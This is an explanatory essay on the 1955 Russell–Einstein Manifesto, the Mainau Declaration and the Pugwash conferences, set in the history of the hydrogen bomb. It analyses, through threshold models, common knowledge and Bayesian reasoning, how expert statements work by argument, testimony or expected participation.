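# The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the Mainau Declaration and Pugwash as precedents for coordination among experts

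## The hydrogen bomb and the scientists who spoke out, 1945–1955

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Mainau Declaration are warnings about nuclear war that eminent scientists published within a week of each other in July 1955. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote the manifesto, and Albert Einstein signed it days before he died. Eighteen Nobel laureates issued the declaration from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance. The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and from 1957 the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss the bomb in private. All three now serve as precedents for experts who want to sound an alarm together, most recently about artificial intelligence. Such a warning may work through its argument, by making readers fear a danger they had ignored, or it may work mainly through its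 signatures, by letting a hesitant scientist or a government see who else is ready to act. Organisers will concentrate on evidence and prose or on recruiting signatories, depending on which explanation they believe.

### Warnings before the hydrogen bomb

The statements of 1955 followed a decade of attempts, most of which failed. In the summer of 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before an arms race could start, and suggested that personal connections between scientists of different nations might help bring it about. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill was not. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined.

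The next attempts came from inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japanese cities and predicted an arms race if it did. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, later the chief organiser of Pugwash, described the committee's report as the first collective opinion by scientists on the political and ethical consequences of their discovery (Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*). A month later Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, gathered 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and had refused them. The petition never reached Truman. At Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised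 against circulating it, and nobody there signed.

Doubts about the bomb were common in Chicago. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of his scientists, only 15 per cent wanted the military simply to use it as a weapon, and most of the rest preferred some kind of demonstration first. But the government did not begin to declassify the petition until 1957. Before then, people outside the project could not be persuaded by it or see who had signed.

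After the war the scientists could speak more freely. The younger ones formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied Congress against a bill that they feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. Congress chose a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Von Hippel counts this as a success, but adds that their influence faded quickly as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to their laboratories. In 1946 Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which set out to raise $1 million for public education. Its members published leaflets, lectured, spoke on the radio and supported some of the first documentary films on nuclear weapons (Mian, Prager and von Hippel 2021). It disbanded in 1951. In the Atomic Scientists' Association, a smaller British body, the vice-presidents who were close to the government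 put what Rotblat calls a virtual veto on antinuclear statements once Britain decided to build its own bomb.

The United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb largely without consulting the public. Government advisers argued over the decision in secret between October 1949 and January 1950. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Truman had already ordered the work to go ahead when the physicist Hans Bethe set out the technical and moral questions for general readers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of April 1950.

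### From Hiroshima to Bikini

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each split releases a few neutrons, which split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. Fusion releases energy by joining very light nuclei, such as those of hydrogen. These nuclei repel one another electrically and combine only at temperatures far above any that chemical explosives can produce. A fission bomb can reach those temperatures, so the designers of the hydrogen bomb used one to ignite the fusion fuel. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, an account for lay readers, Hodgson (1955) pointed out that the weapon was militarily attractive because its size was limited only by what an aircraft could carry.

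The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, had the force of 15 million tons (15 megatons), a thousand times as much. American scientists had already set off a hydrogen device in November 1952, but Bravo was the first that the military could deliver to a target.

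Bravo was also a major accident, with a yield well above the 6 megatons its planners expected. The device sat on an islet in a coral reef, so the fireball touched the surface and threw up large amounts of radioactive debris. Documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) record that the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, but took two days to reach the people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, after fallout had already landed on them. American officials blamed a shift in the wind, but a later US government study attributes the heavy local fallout to the volcano-like character of the explosion.

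Even this might have stayed secret but for a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon*. The boat was 14 miles outside the danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. Ash fell on the 23 crewmen, and they had radiation sickness when they reached port on 14 March. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Rotblat and many others attributed his death to radiation, but the National Security Archive says only that exposure possibly aggravated a liver disease.

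The reaction was worldwide. At a press conference on 31 March, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to reassure the public but conceded that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. In Britain, 130 Labour members of Parliament signed a petition asking their government to try to prevent further explosions. Time's *The Road Beyond Elugelab* dismissed this as impulsive. Within weeks the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium, reasoning that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. Alarm about fallout did not answer that objection, because a government could agree that fallout was dangerous and still distrust the other side.

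### Rotblat and the third stage

Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had worked at Los Alamos and left in 1944, after it became clear that Germany had no serious bomb project. Ten years later he was in Britain, studying the biological effects of radiation. On 13 April 1954 he opened a live BBC television programme on the hydrogen bomb by explaining how the bomb worked. Russell was also a guest, and the two men met for the first time that evening.

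Rotblat in effect told the public that the hydrogen bomb was clean, an explanation he later said was wrong. He had followed the official description of a two-stage weapon, in which a fission bomb ignites the fusion fuel and fusion supplies nearly all the energy. The long-lived radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion comes mainly from split nuclei, so a weapon of this kind would produce a thousand times the blast and heat of the Hiroshima bomb but only slightly more radioactivity.

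A few months later Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the *Lucky Dragon*. Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that the measurements did not fit a clean bomb. He inferred what had fuelled the bomb from its debris, since the quantity of fission products shows how much of the energy came from splitting nuclei. If the fission trigger had given half a megaton, the figure in his published paper, and fusion had given the rest, the fallout would have been about a thirtieth of that from an all-fission bomb of the same power. The contamination suggested a level close to the all-fission figure, so a great deal of material besides the trigger must have split.

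Rotblat concluded that the bomb had a third stage. A casing of uranium-238 surrounded the fusion fuel. This common form of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but it splits when struck by very fast neutrons, which fusion releases in immense numbers. The sequence was therefore fission, fusion, fission, and the last step supplied most of the energy and most of the radioactive debris. Uranium-238 was also cheap. Time's *The U-Bomb*, which drew a similar conclusion from public hints, noted that people had formerly thought of it as an almost valueless residue.

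He decided to publish after the Atomic Energy Commission put out a reassuring statement. As he recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive, the Commission claimed that fallout gave people no more radiation than a chest X-ray. The British government tried to stop him, but his paper appeared in the *Atomic Scientists' Journal* in 1955 and, he says, caused a sensation.

That story rests on one man's memory more than forty years later, but the physics has documentary support from 1955. In *Nature* that May, Sir John Cockcroft, head of Britain's atomic research establishment, wrote that a hydrogen bomb made 100 to 1,000 times more radioactive products than an atom bomb (Cockcroft (1955), in *Radiological Hazards*). A secret report from the Soviet weapons programme, dated 24 August, provided a better check (Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen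 Bomb*). N. M. Emanuel took measurements from a 3-kiloton Soviet fission explosion and scaled them up to the Bikini test under two assumptions. If only a half-megaton trigger had undergone fission, the radiation dose 300 kilometres away should have been 23 times smaller than the Americans had reported. If all the energy had come from fission, the calculated fallout matched the reported fallout almost completely. Emanuel was testing a claim he had read in Rotblat's paper, so he did not discover this independently, but he used Soviet test data and had no reason to favour a British physicist.

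Governments had another reason to stay silent, because debris from a test can reveal a bomb's design. Two researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concluded that British scientists learned the key to the hydrogen bomb from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955, and that Soviet scientists may have learned it from the debris of the first American test.

Still, much of the truth was public before either of the 1955 statements appeared. In February of that year the Atomic Energy Commission published its figures for the Bikini fallout, from which Hodgson took an estimate that a lethal quantity of dust had covered 7,000 square miles. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists remarked that the facts had taken almost a year to emerge from behind the "curtain of secrecy". In June, according to a news agency report that Emanuel cites, Willard Libby of the Commission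 referred openly to a bomb with a uranium-238 casing. A newspaper reader in July 1955 could already know that hydrogen bombs existed, that one could destroy any city, and that the fallout could kill people far outside it. This makes it harder to argue that the manifesto worked by informing the public.

### Two blocs

Signing a statement against the bomb in these years was personally risky, and how risky depended heavily on who else signed. The main powers had split into a Western bloc led by the United States and a communist bloc led by the Soviet Union. The two sides had been deadlocked on disarmament since 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned first, while the Western powers, which had the larger nuclear arsenal, insisted on inspection before any disarmament. Anyone who called simply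 for banning the bomb was therefore taking the Soviet side in the negotiations, even if unintentionally.

The World Peace Council, founded in Warsaw in November 1950, existed to encourage that call. It led a communist peace movement with affiliates across the West. Its president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist and Nobel laureate, and its best-known cause was the Stockholm Appeal, a mass petition for an unconditional nuclear ban. The historian Andrew Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes mutual mistrust: many Western sympathisers avoided the Council because of its partisanship, while pro-Soviet groups dismissed pacifists as defeatists and denounced supporters of world government, including Russell, as stooges of American imperialism. When the Council's British affiliate asked Russell to endorse a new appeal in 1955, he declined.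 He did not think that destroying the existing bombs and promising never to use them would prevent their use in the next world war.

In the United States the suspicion had become McCarthyism, a hunt for communists in public life named after Senator Joseph McCarthy. Scientists were particularly exposed. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had confessed to passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and the FBI then kept a close watch on nuclear scientists who favoured arms control. Oppenheimer, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost his place as a government adviser in 1954. A Westerner who discussed disarmament with Soviet scientists could expect people to call him a communist, a "fellow traveller" (a sympathiser outside the party) or, if they believed neither charge, Rotblat recalls, a dupe. Russell was harder to dismiss than most because he had attacked the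 Soviet regime in print since 1920, and in the 1950s he wrote anti-communist booklets for a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised.

Speaking frankly was risky in Moscow too. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would destroy world civilisation. His rivals answered with the orthodox view that only capitalism would perish. Malenkov's statement weakened him, as Bone relates, and by February 1955 he was out of office.

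Under Stalin, scientists in the two blocs had almost no contact, and both the American and the British atomic scientists had concluded that a conference without Soviet participants would be useless. After Stalin died in March 1953, they began to plan an East–West conference. *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate* (Laucht, 2015) cites archival papers that include a memorandum on an "international congress of scientists" from May 1954 and notes of a British planning meeting that October, which Rotblat attended. Scientists were therefore already discussing an East–West meeting before Russell gave the radio talk of December 1954 that led to the manifesto. The planners had the beginnings of an agenda, but they did not yet have a sponsor famous enough to call the meeting, or any public sign that scientists from both blocs would sign the same text.

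### From broadcast to conference

- **23 December 1954:** Russell warns of the hydrogen bomb in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril".
- **18 April 1955:** Einstein dies. His signature on Russell's draft reaches Russell in Paris the same day.
- **9 July 1955:** Russell presents the manifesto to the press at Caxton Hall in London.
- **15 July 1955:** Eighteen Nobel laureates issue the Mainau Declaration.
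- **18–23 July 1955:** The American, Soviet, British and French leaders meet in Geneva.
- **Late 1956:** Russell cancels a scientists' conference planned for New Delhi in December, after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising.
- **July 1957:** Twenty-two scientists from ten countries hold the first Pugwash conference, in the Nova Scotia village of that name.

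## How a public statement can change what people do

Suppose a chemist in Manchester reads a scientists' warning about the hydrogen bomb in July 1955 and afterwards joins a campaign against nuclear tests. She may have joined because she learned something new from the text, such as that fallout could kill people a hundred miles away. In that case the warning worked by argument, and would have worked equally well without signatures. Or she may have been unable to judge the physics, noticed that several nuclear physicists had signed, and reasoned that they must have had grounds. The signatures were then themselves evidence of the danger, and the warning worked by testimony. Argument and testimony are both forms of persuasion, since each changes what she believes about the danger or the remedy.

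But she may have believed all of it already. Perhaps she had kept quiet because she did not want to be one of a handful of protesters whom her neighbours took for communists, and the list of names showed her that she would have company. In that case, the statement changed her expected participation, meaning her estimate of how many other people would join and which ones, without changing her opinion of the bomb. Governments can also learn about likely support from a statement, for example whether scientists in the rival bloc would publicly back a particular agreement.

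### Thresholds

The standard account of how people wait for one another comes from a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It studies choices, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits to him exceed the costs and he joins too. Granovetter's rioters react to people they have already seen join, but a scientist deciding whether to sign a petition may have to rely on how many others he expects to sign.

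In Granovetter's example, a hundred people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody joins in, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by a single person.

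In general, let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are no higher than x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t. The share that has joined one step later is then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The outcome depends on the exact spread of thresholds. Granovetter took a hundred people with thresholds in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around an average of 25 and varied only how widely they were scattered. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, no more than about six people ended up rioting. Just beyond it, nearly all of them did. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised* (2020), credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a collective action to its distribution.

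A short list of signatures is therefore poor evidence of what a profession thinks. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of a hundred form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent will contain no one willing to start, and another 14 per cent will contain one starter and no one willing to go second. So one laboratory could produce a long petition while another with the same opinions produces no signatures at all.

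Whether people sign a petition, like whether they join a crowd, can depend on how many others already have. Suppose ten scientists all fear the bomb, and each will sign a public warning only if at least five others do. It is stable for nobody to sign, because each scientist sees no other names, and for all ten to sign, because each sees nine. Any number in between is unstable. With one to five names, each signatory sees at most four others and wants to withdraw. With six to nine, anyone who hasn't signed sees at least six names and wants to join. Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. Schelling had also found that such situations can have several stable outcomes, as *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* records.

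More argument about the bomb changes nothing here, because all ten scientists are already convinced and are deterred by the consequences of standing alone. A frightening enough argument might make them readier to accept those consequences, and Granovetter's definition allows for this, since a person's private reasons for acting help to set the threshold. But the thresholds would have to fall in a particular pattern to fill the page. If the argument cut all ten from five to one, the page would still be empty because nobody would sign first. If it made one scientist willing to sign alone and left the rest at five, the page would have one name. To fill the page, it would have to make one scientist willing to sign alone, another willing to sign with one companion, another with two, and so on until five had signed and the remaining five could follow.

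### Common knowledge

All ten scientists would sign if each expected the others to. An organiser might therefore write privately to each of them and propose that they sign on Monday. This may well fail, because a scientist who receives the letter does not know whether his colleagues have received it. Even if he finds out that they have, they may not know that he has. They may then decide not to sign, so he had better not sign either.

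Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls this a coordination problem because each person wants to take part only if others do. Common knowledge solves it. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Lewis gave the idea its first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969). Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, points out that Lewis was, strictly speaking, describing common reason to believe, which people can have without drawing every conclusion in the chain.

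An announcement can create common knowledge of something that everyone present already knew, and so change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an old puzzle as an example. Two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both women already knew that at least one guest was messy. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. A public warning about the hydrogen bomb could likewise have had an effect even if it contained nothing new.

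For this reason Chwe distinguishes the content of a message from its publicity. When the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments made the loaves smaller or quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf was smaller or tasted different, but they could not tell how many others had noticed. Chwe draws the same distinction between an email that shows all its recipients and one that hides them.

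One objection is that nobody thinks through an endless series of "I know that she knows". Chwe cites a theoretical case, devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people have ninety-nine layers of such knowledge and fail to coordinate because they lack the hundredth. Coordination is easier in practice. Theorists have weakened the requirement, for instance to a belief with 90 per cent probability that the other person believes with 90 per cent probability, and so on. People also learn from experience which situations are public, such as meeting someone's eye, and do not work out the layers each time. With a petition, the difficulty falls mainly on those who sign early, because once there are six names on the page, a hesitant scientist with a threshold of five can see that enough people have signed.

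### Conditional signatures

The organiser can also get round the early signatories' difficulty. She asks each of the ten scientists for a signature that she will publish only if she collects at least six. A scientist who agrees risks nothing, because his name will appear only with at least five others, which is all he wanted. Refusing cannot leave him better off, and agreeing may bring about the result he wants, so all ten agree and the warning appears with ten names. None of them has had to change his mind about the bomb, become braver or guess what the others were thinking. They do have to trust the organiser to keep the names to herself if she collects fewer than six.

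The conditional offer also works only if the ten scientists want to sign when enough others do. Chwe contrasts coordination problems with free-rider problems, in which each person would rather leave the work to others, whatever the others do. A scientist who felt that way would refuse the offer and hope that the organizer found six names without him. She could require all ten signatures so that nobody could leave it to the others, but then a single refusal would stop the statement.

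Free riding seriously limits what a public statement can achieve among governments. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the Soviet Union would break a test moratorium, so proof that others were willing to begin one would not have satisfied them. Chwe's coordination problems can be solved without changing anyone's motives, but rivals who expect cheating need inspection, penalties or some other change in what they stand to gain.

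### Opinions that people hide

The organiser in the example knew that all ten scientists feared the bomb. In reality, people whose dissent could put them at risk tend to hide it from one another as well as from the authorities. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolutions on this. He separates a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she declares. In choosing what to declare, she weighs the rewards and punishments for each position against the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. The rewards of siding with the opposition grow as more people do so.

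In one of Kuran's examples, universal support for the government and universal support for the opposition are both stable, with a tipping point at 20 per cent. If people expect more than that share of the population to side openly with the opposition, its support grows until it is unanimous, and if they expect less, its support falls to nothing. Kuran then makes private opinion more hostile to the government, until a fifth of the people privately want the opposition's whole programme. The tipping point drops to 15 per cent, but nobody speaks out, because the first to do so would still suffer for it. He concludes that a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. Exposing opinions that people had been hiding can start a revolution, but in another of his examples too few people privately favour change for any jump in expectations to produce a lasting movement.

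Applied to expert warnings, the theory implies that argument and expected participation play different roles. Years of lectures and articles may have no visible effect while bringing a profession closer to the point where a list of names can prompt its members to act. An observer who looked only at that final step would underestimate how much the earlier argument contributed.

Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions surprise even well-informed observers. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced him, privately expected him to survive. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later extended the account to the revolutions of 1989, arguing that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, by suppressing their dislike of their governments. This fits the facts, but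 a theory based on opinions that nobody could see beforehand would fit almost any sudden movement. Independent measurements of private opinion are more convincing. Chwe reports a 1972 survey in which only 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most whites in their area did. Among atomic scientists, the Chicago laboratory's 1945 poll recorded doubts that the public could not see.

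### What a signature proves about the danger

How strongly an expert's signature on a warning supports the claim of danger depends on how much more likely the expert is to sign if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, that a war with hydrogen bombs would end civilisation. Suppose also that two physicists independently sign a warning, and that each is four times more likely to sign if such a war would end civilisation than if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by four for each signature. The first raises them to 4 to 4, a probability of 0.5, and the second raises them to 16 to 4, a probability of 0.8.

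If the signatories would have signed any text against the bomb, whatever the facts, they are as likely to sign when the danger is unreal as when it is real. Each signature then multiplies the odds by one, and the reader's estimate stays at 0.2 whether two people sign or two million. A Western reader who thought that the communist peace movement's supporters signed whatever their leaders proposed may well have been wrong about them, but given that belief, he had no reason to revise his estimate when he heard how many people had signed the Stockholm Appeal.

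Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because experts influence one another. Suppose a physicist who judges for himself signs with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, but the second physicist judges for himself only half the time and otherwise copies the first. Once the first has signed, the second signs with probability 0.9 if the danger is real (0.5 plus half of 0.8) and 0.6 if it is not (0.5 plus half of 0.2). His signature is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If a reader who has seen the first signature puts the probability of danger at 0.5, the second raises it to 0.6, whereas an independent signature would have raised it to 0.8. If the second physicist always copied the first, his signature would not raise it at all.

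Signatories' judgments can also be correlated when nobody copies anyone else. If a thousand scientists sign because they accept the same fallout measurements, and would have accepted them even if the measurements were wrong, their signatures give the reader no more evidence than the measurements do. This undermines a popular argument for trusting large numbers of people, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that these two conditions, independence and competence, are in basic tension. For example, the scientists who understood fallout best in 1955 were likely to have worked from the same few measurements.

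How far to discount a second expert therefore depends on his relationship to the first. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works through three cases in which the right response to a pair of experts changes with the reader's prior beliefs about their relationship. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that an opinion which depends on another adds nothing to it. A physicist who signed because Einstein had signed might first have made sure that Einstein understood the subject. His signature would then be some evidence about Einstein's judgement.

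Thresholds also make signatures harder to interpret as testimony. A growing public list attracts people partly because it is growing, so later signatories may be responding more to who has already signed than to the danger. Their names still help to show who is willing to take part. Conditional signatures keep more of their value as evidence when an organiser collects them separately and in confidence, because each signatory has to make up his mind about the text before he knows who else has signed.

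### Who the others are

So far the ten scientists have cared only about numbers, but people generally care who the others are. Granovetter describes a man who will join a riot when half of a crowd of a hundred has joined. Forty-eight people have, so he stays out. But suppose he knows twenty people in the crowd, fifteen of them rioters, and gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. He then counts 63 rioters (30 for the fifteen friends and 33 for the strangers) out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Such ties can also stop a movement. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth added friendships to a simulated crowd in which all hundred had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter. Kuran too weights people differently, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.

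In the 1950s the relevant differences were often political. Suppose five of the ten scientists are Western and five are Soviet, and each will sign only if at least two from the other bloc sign. If only the five Western scientists signed, they would all withdraw, because none would have the two Soviet co-signers they required. But if two from each bloc signed, all four would stay and the other six would join them. This is the reasoning behind a balanced list, a set of signatories chosen from opposing political camps so that no camp can claim or dismiss the statement. Balance may also strengthen the statement as testimony, since people with opposed loyalties are less likely to have signed for the same partisan reason.

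An additional name can also deter others from signing. A Western scientist who would have signed alongside five moderate colleagues might refuse if a prominent communist joined them. Such considerations could matter even to a Nobel laureate like the German chemist Otto Hahn, who refused to join Russell. The simple threshold model leaves this out because it assumes that people who have joined never leave when more join. Granovetter acknowledges exceptions, such as a cautious rioter who joins once half the crowd has but leaves when the total passes 90 per cent, for fear of official reprisals.

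### Telling the channels apart

When many people sign statements within a short time, they have not necessarily influenced one another. The sociologist Max Weber observed that when a shower begins, many people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment, each in response to the rain. Scientists who spoke out after the Bikini test may likewise have been responding to the test rather than to one another. However, we would expect different results from each channel of influence.

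| What to look at | Argument | Testimony | Expected participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the text | Works best with facts or reasons that readers lacked | Can work with familiar content if the experts had not spoken before | Can work with familiar content if readers had not known who was willing |
| The same text without names | Works as before | Loses most of its effect | Loses most of its effect |
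| Private or public delivery | Makes little difference | Makes little difference if the reader sees the names | Public delivery works much better |
| Order of joining | People join as the text reaches them | People join after experts they trust | People join as the list reaches their thresholds |
| Who acts afterwards | People who had not been worried | People who had been unsure and defer to the signatories | People who were already worried but silent |

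The best experimental evidence compares private with public delivery. In 2019, Arias published a study of a radio programme about violence against women in Mexico, combining a field experiment with a natural experiment. Some people heard the programme privately and others as a public broadcast. If it worked by persuading individuals, private listening should also have changed attitudes, but Arias found no evidence that it did. Public transmission increased both rejection of violence and support for gender equality. Unexpectedly, it also made listeners more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply came to expect better behaviour from their neighbours. The experiment shows that publicity can have an effect separate from that of content. However, it concerned a social norm, and people may be easier to persuade in private about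 a technical danger that is new to them.

The order in which people joined is harder to interpret. Granovetter suggests estimating a person's threshold from the number who acted before them, but warns that chance events and poor information disturb the sequence. A letter may have arrived late, for example. He describes a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first took up family planning. Dozier estimated what determined the women's thresholds in 18 of the villages and used the result to predict the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when he could explain less than half of the variation in thresholds. They were far better when he could explain more than half, although some of the explanatory variables could not have been measured in advance. The order of signatures on a petition can help estimate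 thresholds only if signers could see the earlier names, which they can't when conditional signatures are published all at once.

Testimony and expected participation are the hardest pair to separate because both depend on who signed. It helps to ask which signatories mattered to which readers. A nuclear physicist learns little about fallout from the signature of a philosopher like Russell, but may take courage from it. A layman might accept a physicist's judgment of the danger without ever wanting to share his politics. Letters and diaries from before a statement can show whether a later campaigner was already afraid, and those from afterwards can show whether he wrote about the danger or about the others taking part. Historians have to rely on such records for the statements of 1955.

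A statement's effect on what people do also depends on whether it is an appeal or a pledge. People who sign an appeal ask others, usually governments, to act, and show that they are willing to be named in public. A pledge commits the signatories themselves to do or refuse something, such as work on weapons. A colleague deciding whether to refuse such work learns more from a pledge, because a scientist can sign an appeal for disarmament and still design bombs.

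## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto: its argument and its signatories

### From a broadcast to a draft

Bertrand Russell spoke about the hydrogen bomb on BBC radio just after the nine o'clock news on 23 December 1954, to an audience of between six and seven million. The BBC had wanted something lighter. According to McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), an annotated edition of the script, a producer proposed following him with talks by a journalist and by the runner Roger Bannister, so that listeners could compare the views of three generations. Russell replied that he intended "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind to turn back from universal suicide". He added that the producer would have no trouble finding some other old man, and the BBC dropped the idea.

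Russell had already made most of his points that year in a book and in articles. For the broadcast he added quotations from Lord Adrian, a Nobel laureate in physiology and president of the Royal Society, and two retired air force commanders, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert. All three had said that another world war might destroy mankind. The Spectator's reviewer (*Television and Radio*, 1954) found the talk far more disturbing than *1984*. Russell told his cousin that the broadcast had brought an avalanche of letters, most of them sympathetic.

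He thought ignorance was only one obstacle to peace. Governments on both sides might want an accommodation, he said, but neither dared to say so convincingly. He compared them to two duellists, each afraid of dying but also afraid of being called a coward if he admits it. The duel could end only if friends of both men proposed terms that the two could accept at the same moment. This is a coordination problem like Chwe's, and more frightening descriptions of the weapons would not help either government to speak first.

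Russell wanted neutral countries to play the part of the friends. They would appoint a commission of neutral experts to report on what a hydrogen bomb war would do to everyone, including neutral countries, and then ask the great powers whether they agreed. An early draft of the talk named India as a country that might appoint the commission, and Russell put the plan to Nehru in London in February 1955. The historian Andrew Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, judges that Russell thought the plan more promising than any declaration by scientists until the Indian government backed away in late March.

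The declaration began with two letters to Russell about the broadcast. The German physicist Max Born wrote on 21 January, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the communist physicist who led the World Peace Council, wrote on 31 January. Each suggested a campaign by scientists (Blitz, 2000, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*). Born wanted a warning from Nobel laureates, and later organised one with Otto Hahn. Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference to prepare a statement. Russell told Time that he had particularly valued Joliot-Curie's letter because its author was "a noted Communist". But he did not want the conference to come first. Bone thinks this was probably because few Western scientists would attend one held by the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a pro-Soviet body of which Joliot-Curie was also president. Russell instead proposed a declaration by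 a few eminent men with "no common political complexion".

On 11 February Russell asked Einstein whether they could find "six men of the very highest scientific repute", with Einstein at their head, to make a solemn statement on the need to avoid war, according to McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. Einstein replied that they might include politically tinged people like Joliot-Curie if people from the other side offset them. The two men had disagreed about the Soviet Union. In 1947 Einstein had asked Russell to support the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, and Russell had refused because he thought it useless to try to conciliate the Russians. He was then arguing for strong diplomatic pressure on Moscow, which Blitz takes to include the threat of war. Einstein thought Soviet leaders had understandable reasons to fear international inspectors. Blitz attributes Russell's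 later change of mind chiefly to the Soviet bomb of 1949, the hydrogen bomb and McCarthyism.

Einstein was too ill to write, so Russell drafted the manifesto by revising a typescript of his December broadcast, "Man's Peril". He cut the duellists, the named experts and a passage on geological time, and toned down the physics. In the broadcast he had said that a bomb could now be 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The manifesto gives the figure as 2,500, which matches the American physicist Ralph Lapp's point in May 1954 that returns would diminish beyond about 50 megatons. A war that was "quite likely" to end the human race in the broadcast "might quite possibly" do so in the July manifesto, and the closing threat of "universal death" became a risk of it.

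Russell also bargained over the politics of the text. Joliot-Curie asked him to consult Eric Burhop, a physicist at University College London who belonged to the British section of the World Federation. When they finished, early in April, the draft no longer included the neutral commission and opened with a call for scientists to meet in conference. Joliot-Curie would get the conference he wanted, but only after Russell's small group of eminent men had made its statement.

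Russell posted this draft to Einstein on 5 April. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* prints the reply of 11 April, in which Einstein approved both the text and the proposed signatories in three sentences. Russell learned of Einstein's death on 18 April from the pilot of his flight from Rome to Paris and assumed that the plan had failed, but Einstein's letter was waiting at his hotel.

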